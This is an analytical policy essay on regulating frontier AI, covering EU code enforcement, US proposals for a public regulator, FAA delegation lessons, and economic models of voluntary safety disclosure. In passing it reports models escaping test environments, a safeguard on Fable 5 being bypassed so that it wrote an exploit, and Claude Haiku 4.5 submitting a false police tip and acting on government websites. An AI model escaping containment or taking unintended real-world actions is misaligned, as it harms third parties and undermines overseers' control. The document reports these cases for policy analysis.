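*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, aren't on the list either.

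A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the act, and the Commission will focus on checking whether it follows the code. A company that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the code's and explain any gaps. The company may also get more requests for information and for access to its models. By not signing, Meta avoided the code's commitments, but it must still comply with the act and may face closer scrutiny than competitors that signed.

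Article 56 of the AI Act also lets the Commission replace a code with its own binding common rules if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. It hasn't needed to, since the Commission and a board of member-state representatives have confirmed that this code is adequate. The power still gives companies less reason to want a very weak code. Thomas's federal supervisor would have a similar power.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

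The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026, a year after they began to apply. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply (SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025)). The AI Office can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage is higher for companies with revenue above €500 million, so one with €20 billion could owe €600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) that corrective orders would probably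 outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to August 29. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission didn't name the recipients but reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

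The safety requests followed incidents in which models escaped their test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A Commission spokesman said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission is building secure facilities to test models itself. The requests can lead to formal proceedings, but by early December no outlet had reported a fine against a model developer under these rules.

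### What the separation leaves exposed

The main advantage of leaving enforcement to government is that companies can't escape their legal obligations by withdrawing. A company can leave the EU code at any time but, unlike one that left the planned Standards Authority, would still have to obey the law behind the rules. A listed American company can't opt out of FASB's rules at all. Separate drafting also makes political interference easier to see, because officials who want a weaker rule have to press an outside body or overrule it. Political pressure on FASB still succeeded in 1994 and 2009, even though it was easy to see.

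Europe's arrangement is also weaker because the experts who wrote the EU code had a temporary job, whereas FASB, as a permanent body, could bring back its stock option rule when politics changed. The AI Office will review the code at least every two years, but it has to invite companies to sign each new version, which gives them a fresh chance to object. It also chairs a task force of signatories that discusses how to apply the code. The meetings help settle technical questions, but companies that lost an argument during the drafting could raise it again there as a question of interpretation.

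The drafters anticipated some of these problems. In a statement published with the code, they asked for regular reviews and a way to make emergency updates in rare cases. They also asked for a confidential whistleblower channel, which the AI Office now has. They had written the safety chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and warned that the act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, could soon cover hundreds of models.

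Their most expensive request was for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, with much better pay and faster hiring for technical experts. Outside drafters can write a rule requiring a developer to justify its risk tiers, but the AI Office needs its own experts to tell when the justification is wrong.

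## A public regulator with its own experts and powers

The EU's AI Office enforces rules that outside experts drafted. A government could instead have its own staff write the standards, test the models and order dangerous ones off the market. No country does all of this for frontier AI yet. Three American proposals, two of them from AI companies, would have the government do part of this.

### Why the job might belong to the state

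If a model helps someone start an epidemic, most of the people who fall ill will never have dealt with its developer or had a seat in the industry body that set its safety tests. But they can vote, and a legislator who creates a weak agency may lose an election over it. This accountability to voters is the best argument for a public regulator, and it persuades people who agree on little else. In September 2026, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies both signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), which asked for government to set binding standards instead of leaving them to AI companies. That month, Republican Senator Josh Hawley's answer to executives who wanted to help write the rules was "no, no, no", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

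A government agency can also compel a company to hand over documents, even if the company would rather leave the scheme, and the agency's penalties carry the authority of an elected legislature. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is a crime, while a developer that misleads a private evaluator may have broken only a contract.

To judge whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, a tester needs to know what does work, and governments classify much of that knowledge. OpenAI concedes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that no private company can replicate the federal government's classified intelligence and weapons expertise, and adds in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that no state can either. Secrecy therefore requires government to be in charge of the testing, but not every tester has to be a civil servant,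 since private contractors already hold security clearances and build nuclear weapons parts.

### The three proposals

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Hawley and Blumenthal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | A qualified outside evaluator, possibly a government agency | The Commerce Department's CAISI | The Energy Department |
| Models covered | Above 10^25 operations, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research | The "most capable", with thresholds to be set | Above 10^26 operations |
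| Can a bad result stop a release? | Yes, in listed circumstances | No | No |

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to airplanes, which can kill many people if badly designed. Amodei wants compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, or reverse its release. Press accounts call this a plan for an AI version of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The comparison fits the FAA's powers better than its staffing, because Amodei would accept private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects.

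The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would let the agency seek fines, bar a developer from releasing more models until it had corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use. One option it suggests for guarding against political abuse is to let the agency act only on listed violations, never on its own assessment of the risk. If agency scientists then found that a model could coach a beginner through growing a virus, but the developer and its evaluator both rated the danger as low, the agency could question the evaluator's qualifications or access but couldn't act on its scientists' finding. The FAA, by contrast, can ground an aircraft on its own judgment. The problem would disappear if the agency were itself the evaluator, which the framework calls the ideal. Anthropic's October draft bill moved further from that ideal by using registered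 private evaluators.

OpenAI's plan, dated June 2, would make CAISI permanent by law, have its director report to a cabinet secretary, and give it classified computers and more flexible hiring rules. Once CAISI was ready, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. CAISI would recommend safeguards, and the developer would decide whether to release the model and would publish its response. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. A Congress that disliked the requirement could therefore defeat it by underfunding CAISI. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) notes that the plan specifies this override much more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depends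 on.

The third plan is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill that Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing program, some of it classified. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department asked for, including code, training data and the model's weights. Releasing a model without complying would cost at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* cites the department's supercomputers and national-security research as reasons for choosing it.

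Under the bill, a developer has to submit to the tests but doesn't have to pass them, and could release a model immediately after a terrible report. The same article therefore overstates the bill when it describes it as creating "pre-market approvals". The program is meant mainly to collect evidence, and within 360 days the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, possibly including licenses. The department would also have to develop options, up to nationalization, in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted by Biometric Update, has cautioned that testing before release is "not enough" and wants incident reporting as well, which this bill lacks.

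### Prospects in Congress

None of these plans is law. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. A year later, its sponsors were still asking for a vote and told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

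A more promising negotiation involved Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

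The Democrats who take over Congress in January have many proposals for a public regulator. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several, including a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Senator Mark Warner would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent, lead model testing. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). But the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on December 4 that lawmakers haven't settled on the core of a bill or on what should happen to state laws. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, more than the Democrats will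 have, and President Trump could veto whatever passes.

### Whether government can do the work

People who prefer a private body usually say that government lacks the experts, can't pay for them and moves too slowly. CAISI's recent history seems to support them. The center had $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* argues that the center has neither the resources nor the powers to evaluate the most advanced threats independently.

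Britain shows that this is partly a choice. Its AI Security Institute has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. That comparison includes half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, in CAISI's budget. Without the loan, the funding ratio is about eight to one (Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026)). The British institute gets roughly $80 million to $90 million a year, though Britain's AI industry is much smaller than that of the United States.

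Salaries explain less of the gap than one might expect. The British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, and ordinary US civil-service pay stops a little below $200,000. These ceilings are similar, and both are far below what a leading lab pays. The British institute still manages to recruit, perhaps because competing for engineers is cheaper in London than in San Francisco and because its work has visible effects. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI has attracted strong people too, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on models at OpenAI.

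Both bodies depend on developers' goodwill to see unreleased models. CAISI examines models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, but can't require any of these companies to keep giving it access. OpenAI's report on GPT 5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some and shared them in confidence, but outsiders can't check because the administration stopped it in June from publishing its own assessments.

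A more reasonable worry is that a public regulator would be too slow. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported an argument on X in which Sacks compared any AI regulator to a department of motor vehicles and predicted long queues of models waiting for approval while China went ahead. If five labs each released a major model every three months, an agency able to test one a month would fall eight models behind in a year. Sacks would not make those models wait for approval, while OpenAI would allow their release untested once the deadline passed. Hiring more testers would work better than either approach. A private body would need just as many testers, and FINRA, even with all its staff, took 32 months to adopt one contested rule.

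A deeper difficulty is that nobody quite knows how to measure what the tests are meant to assess. Elham Tabassi, a former AI adviser at the standards institute, says in Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues' *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (2026) that an AI regulator would have to "build the ruler and use it both at the same time". Tabassi contrasts this with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had settled methods of drug trial to rely on, but the FDA's own demands helped create those methods. In 1938 Congress began requiring companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe, ten years before a British trial of streptomycin helped make randomized trials standard. It did not require proof that drugs worked until 1962. Tabassi also warns that people hear "passed" as "safe" and that developers start training models to pass, which are problems for any tester, public or private.

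### What the government did in June

The Trump administration stopped a model in 2026 without a regulator built for the purpose. Amazon researchers had bypassed a safeguard on Anthropic's new Fable 5 model. According to Anthropic, they simply asked it to read some software and fix the flaws, and it found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then issued the export-control order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. TechCentral describes the order as stretching a law for physical goods to cover a cloud service.

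Anthropic replied that less capable models from its rivals could do the same thing. If so, the order removed two products but left the same danger available in other companies' models. Financial Express, citing the news agency UPI, links the restrictions to a dispute involving Anthropic's models and the Pentagon. A regulator with a duty to publish its reasons would have had to say which explanation was right.

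CAISI appears to have tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities. According to Transformer, CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence. The decision resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and chief of staff Susie Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it.

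A more regular process has followed, but it is not very open. An executive order in early June put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of evaluating risks from frontier models, although OpenAI wanted the civilians at CAISI to do it, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). By August the labs were taking part in White House reviews that were officially voluntary. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, told Klonick that many in industry considered the reviews mandatory and that they covered only cybersecurity. Because the administration has not published the review framework, developers can't be sure what they have to pass, and the public can't tell that the government may never have tested a cleared model for biological risks.

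Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". Yet for a few weeks the administration decided which models could be sold, without the published standards or appeals that the FDA has. The Fable order took effect overnight, which shows that government is not always slow. These events are poor evidence against a regulator created by statute, because the statute could have required a test, a written reason and a quick hearing. But they show how an administration may behave with a lot of discretion, and a new agency would answer to the same president.

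That is a bigger problem for CAISI than pay. It has had no permanent director since July. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and has asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Some people think this closeness could bring the center more money and prominence, but it could also let the White House soften a finding about a company it likes. Congress could require the center to publish its findings by a fixed date, which would at least make interference visible.

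### Could Congress pay for a good agency?

Mark Thomas, who proposed the FINRA-style design, grants that Congress could fund a public agency as generously as industry could fund a private one, but says it never does. CAISI, for example, would get $20 million a year under a bill to make it permanent, although the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks it needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount and withdrew it. According to Transformer, House rules barred the committee from exceeding the $20 million ceiling set by the appropriations committee.

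Thomas is right about the annual budgets of small technical offices, but "never" is too strong. When Congress wants an agency to keep up with a rich industry, it can make the industry pay and loosen the civil-service limits on salaries. Banks pay fees to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines them and sets its own pay scales. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it licenses. Since 1992, drug companies' fees have helped the FDA hire reviewers, and in return the agency has deadlines for its decisions. Critics say this arrangement makes the FDA too eager to please the companies, so fees bring some of the risk that Thomas's private body would face.

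Thomas's own levy on computing power could just as easily pay for examiners at a public agency.

He has a better case on salaries. Even the bank regulators pay far less than the $1 million a year he estimates for a skilled AI engineer. The Energy Department can partly avoid this problem because contractors run most of its national laboratories and employ the scientists, so civil-service pay limits don't apply to them. That may be the best argument for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill's choice of department. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, favors short "tours of duty" for people from industry. Those would help with expertise, but examiners who expect to return to an AI company in two years have a reason not to upset it.

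### What the aviation regulator delegated to Boeing

The FAA, which Amodei holds up as a model, has for decades let manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work on its behalf. Boeing paid the employees who decided whether its designs met the government's rules. It had about 1,500 of them when it was developing the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people.

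Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a bad reading from a single sensor. The FAA had largely let Boeing assess how dangerous a failure of that software would be.

*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the House transportation committee's September 2020 report, found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the MCAS software activated by mistake in a simulator session years before the crashes. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would need only about four. Several Boeing employees with authority delegated by the FAA knew about the result but didn't tell the agency. Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual didn't know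 about the change. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39 percent of respondents doing delegated work said they had experienced undue pressure.

Besides the failures of delegation, the committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's request on other safety questions. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that FAA engineers didn't fully understand MCAS, partly because Boeing had presented it as a small change to an existing system. The agency had the power to refuse the certificate but didn't know it had a reason to.

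Congress responded in December 2020 by tightening delegation without abolishing it. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who do this work. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical new feature. Keeping delegation was defensible, because the FAA could not have replaced thousands of specialists, and American airlines went from 2009 until 2025 without a major fatal crash under a system in which manufacturers did much of the checking.

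An AI agency would find it harder than the FAA to decide what work to delegate to developers. Engineers have understood most parts of an airliner for decades, and the FAA could safely leave many of those to Boeing while its own staff studied what was new. In a frontier model, the abilities that worry people most are usually the new ones, and the developer's staff see them first. A regulator with CAISI's present budget would have to trust much of what those employees reported, whatever powers Congress gave it.

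## What developers disclose when the choice is theirs

A regulator without enough testers of its own has to rely on what developers tell it, and customers and the public rely on developers even more. According to an old argument in economics, this is less of a problem than it seems, because companies with good news will publish it and everyone can infer that the companies that stay silent have bad news.

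### Why companies might disclose without a law

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose ten developers know how safe their models are. Customers don't know, but would pay more for a safer model. If all ten developers keep quiet, customers assume that each model is of average safety and pay accordingly. The safest developer publishes its test results to get a higher price. That lowers the average safety of the nine still silent, which gives the second safest a reason to publish. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain from publishing, and customers can infer from its silence that it is the worst.

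If the AI market worked this way, a disclosure law would add very little. But the argument needs all of the following to be true:

- Every developer knows how safe its model is, and customers know that it knows.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- Customers can check what a developer discloses, or courts punish lies.
- Customers notice when a developer keeps quiet, and assume the worst.
- Customers care enough about the harm in question to pay more to avoid it.

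Some markets come fairly close to what the theory predicts. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios studied salad dressings before and after US law made nutrition labels compulsory. Before the law, every low-fat dressing had a label, while most of the fattier ones did not. The theory was right about which companies would disclose. But the fattiest dressings lost market share once they had to carry a label, so customers had not worked out from the missing labels how fatty those dressings were.

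### What a cost of disclosure does

Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that when disclosure is costly, the unraveling stops before every firm discloses. Writing the report is usually the smallest part of that cost. A developer may help thieves by explaining how it guards its models, or invite copyright suits by describing its training data.

A simple version of the model makes the effect easy to calculate. Let *v* be a developer's safety quality, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and suppose customers pay exactly the quality they expect. Disclosure costs *c*, so a developer that discloses earns *v* − *c*. If every developer below some cutoff keeps quiet, customers expect a silent one to have half the cutoff quality, and pay that. A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

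*v* − *c* = *v*/2, so *v* = 2*c*

If disclosure costs 0.1, the cutoff is 0.2, and the worst fifth of developers stay silent. Customers pay 0.1 for each silent developer's model. That price is right on average, but customers can't tell a developer at 0.19 from one at 0.01, and the public would most like to know about the one at 0.01. If disclosure costs 0.25, half the developers stay silent, and at 0.5 all of them do.

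This version assumes that customers pay for safety in full, which is optimistic. A bank that buys a coding assistant wants good code and doesn't want to leak its clients' data, but it isn't paying to protect strangers from a pandemic. If customers pay half as much for each unit of safety, the cutoff doubles to 0.4. If they pay a fifth as much, it reaches 1, and even the safest developer has no reason to publish. This assumption may be the argument's biggest weakness, because the worst risks from frontier models fall mostly on people who aren't the developer's customers.

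*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that even when the law requires a developer to describe its training data, the developer may rationally ignore the requirement if the description would expose it to more serious liability. One way to enforce California's training-data rule is through the state's unfair competition law, which carries a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. By comparison, Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

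### Claims nobody can check and tests nobody runs

If a developer can claim excellent security at no risk, every developer will, and customers will learn nothing. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) accepts that a developer could understate the risks of models that only its own staff use, since outsiders can't check. It still considers the incentive to mislead weak, because California makes large developers publish how they manage those risks, and regulators could later hold the written record against them. That seems optimistic, because a written record helps only once somebody suspects a problem, and few outsiders can suspect a problem with a model they have never seen. The paper's better evidence is that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment in 2026, though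 no law required it.

Developers can also avoid bad results by not running a test, and customers who see no result can't tell whether the developer withheld it or never had it. One revealing test is a human uplift trial, in which some people attempt a dangerous task with a model's help and others attempt it without. No company had run one on the flagship models graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). A bad result would be very awkward to publish, but such trials are also slow and expensive, so their absence doesn't prove that anyone was avoiding the answer.

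### What companies showed for their 2023 promises

In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded 15 companies to make the eight voluntary commitments set out in its *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, and Apple joined them in 2024. The third commitment was to protect the weights of unreleased models from hackers and disloyal staff, for example by giving access only to employees who need it. The sixth was to publish reports on what new models can do, where they fall short and how the company tested them.

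In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

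The average company could show that it had kept 53 percent of its promises. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13. All 16 companies had reported what their models can do. The average score was 34 percent for rewarding outsiders who report flaws and 17 percent for securing model weights. Eleven companies scored zero on weight security, and none got full marks. This is roughly what the theory predicts, since capabilities help sell a model, while customers rarely ask about weight security and couldn't check the answer.

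A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence; the company may still have protected its weights. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of a company's defenses could help an attacker. But for each of the three questions on weight security, at least one company had published enough to pass, so the others could probably have disclosed something without much danger. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments include a public progress report, perhaps after six months. The 2026 White House accord does not require one.

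The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places. Wang and colleagues put their average at 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. The study can't separate any effect of Forum membership from other explanations. The members are also some of the largest AI companies, with plenty of staff to write reports, and Amazon and Meta had belonged for only about seven months when the scoring period ended. The other ten included companies such as Adobe and Palantir, and some of the commitments made little sense for companies that mostly don't build models.

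### Newer scores for transparency and safety

Disclosure has since declined on at least one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

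The fall in the average score overstates how much disclosure declined, because the 2025 edition asked new questions and added companies that scored badly. But companies in both editions also lost points: Meta lost 29, Mistral 37 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost between 2 and 6. Harder questions may explain the small drops, but they don't explain why AI21 Labs stopped publishing its computing and energy use in 2025, after doing so in 2024.

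The top three companies on the transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. A corporate customer can send a supplier a list of questions and refuse to sign until it gets answers, so the conditions for unraveling are better in this market than in the consumer market. Companies seem to disclose what their customers ask about. IBM scored only 53 percent on the White House commitments, which focus more on dangerous capabilities, while the index includes many questions about training data, a concern for corporate lawyers.

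The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from an excellent one.

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety. For the July 2026 edition of its grades, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3.

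| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | B− | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | B− | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D | F | No |
| xAI | F | D | D− | No |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | F | D− | F | No |

The top three companies got their best grades for information sharing, so the experts rated their openness above the safety work they disclosed. The four companies that didn't answer the institute's survey took the bottom four places. Answering the survey counts toward the grade, so the comparison is partly circular, but the result looks like the cutoff in the model, where the worst companies stay silent. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, which users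 can download and modify (in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*).

The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are true, since it can't verify them. It also couldn't grade spending on protecting model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. Three years after the White House commitments, outsiders still know very little about whether companies kept the one to invest in this protection.

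### Revisions that developers don't announce

A safety framework is public, but the developer can change it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Many smaller changes to these frameworks have had no news coverage.

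In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Developers published explanations for eight of the revisions, but xAI published none for its four. The eight explanations did not clearly describe 64 percent of the changes that mattered. They omitted 30 percent entirely and mentioned only the general area of the other 34 percent.

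Three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. Developers failed to clearly announce 70 percent of weakenings, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind's framework once had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an illustration. A later version dropped the number and referred to "historical rates". In announcing that version, Google said it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

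Zhu worked alone and used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding and all the reliability checks. The models' answers often differed on whether a developer had announced a change fully or only in part, so the 30 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent figure. Their answers were much more consistent on whether a change strengthened or weakened a commitment.

These results count against the unraveling argument because the usual explanations for withholding information don't apply. A developer can publish a marked-up copy of its framework for almost nothing, and anyone can check it against the old text. Anthropic did this for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which it did not clearly announce 58 of 86 changes. If customers treated a missing list of changes as a warning, Anthropic would have had a good reason to publish one, so apparently very few of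 them check.

California's law requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework. The share of unannounced changes was 60 percent in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. This shows no obvious improvement, but eight revisions are too few to support a stronger conclusion. A justification can explain the general idea of a revision without listing what changed. Zhu would require developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, which would take little effort and make an auditor's job much easier.

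### Incidents that came out late

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam. They later called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On October 9 the company published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which said Claude had also taken unintended actions on other real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

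Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. The police had the tip, but they could hardly have guessed where it came from. The delay also shows a problem with the first premise of the unraveling argument, that a company knows its own record. For part of those two months, Anthropic seems not to have known what its model had done, so it had nothing to disclose or conceal. California's law probably didn't require a report, since nobody was hurt.

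California makes a more serious allegation in its lawsuit against OpenAI. It alleges that the company knew how often it had lost control of its agents and chose to publish a lower number. In other cases, outsiders find the problem first, as Amazon's researchers did when they got around a safeguard on Anthropic's Fable 5.

Public counts of AI incidents can't fill this gap. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 (Help Net Security, *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, 2026). But the database relies largely on news reports, so a failure inside a lab appears only if the lab or a leaker mentions it.

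State filings might eventually help, but nobody seems to have published a systematic assessment of them yet. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state can pass incident reports to legislators, the governor and federal agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, but customers can't request them, so they can't tell whether a developer has reported any incidents.

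SB 53's fines also cover a large developer's materially false statements about its own compliance (National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026)). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that discovering these statements will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues for disclosure over technical requirements because lawmakers can then write rules for risks that have already appeared. That order is sensible, provided the disclosures are good enough to show which risks have appeared.

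### Whether a stock market listing helps

A listed company has to tell investors about material risks, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them, which makes its claims more believable. A 2023 SEC rule also requires listed companies to publicly report a material cybersecurity incident, normally within four business days of deciding it is material. The theft of a leading model's weights would very likely qualify. Under SB 53, the developer would have to report the same theft only if it led to death or injury, and the public wouldn't see the report.

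But a fact is material only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, and a false tip to the Philadelphia police wouldn't move the share price of a large AI company. The cybersecurity rule concerns a company's own systems, so it might not cover an attack by its model on someone else's. Investors also care about a disaster mainly to the extent that the company would have to pay for it, and in a large enough catastrophe, most of the losses would fall on people who own no shares.

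A listing could even make developers disclose less. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the SEC's main antifraud rule that covers misleading statements, although a half-truth can. Shareholders can sue over a specific claim that turns out to be false, such as that a developer's filter blocks 99 percent of dangerous questions about biology, but courts often dismiss suits over vague statements like "we take safety seriously". A cautious lawyer would therefore recommend the vague version. In terms of the model, a listing raises the cost of disclosure.

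Listed companies do no better than private ones in the few available comparisons. Google and Meta have been listed for more than a decade, and both got lower safety grades in July than Anthropic, which was then private. Meta also scored below OpenAI, also private, on both safety and transparency. Differences in management could easily explain these gaps. Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 allows a better test, because anyone can compare the model reports it published before the filing with later ones, which its securities lawyers will read before publication.

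## Whether a developer can pay for reliable scrutiny of itself

Unlike investors, who can compare only what a developer publishes, an outside evaluator can go in and check it. But under the White House accord, Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays the firm that evaluates it. Accountants, rating agencies and pollution auditors have worked under this issuer-pays arrangement for decades.

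### What an honest report costs the verifier

Suppose a verification firm expects to earn $20 million in future fees from one developer. Its staff conclude that the developer's safeguards are inadequate. Reporting this would raise the chance of losing the client by 60 percentage points, so honesty has an expected cost of $12 million. A false report would keep the client, but if the government discovered it, the firm would lose a license worth $50 million. If *p* is the chance of discovery, honesty pays only when

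50*p* > 12, or *p* > 24 percent.

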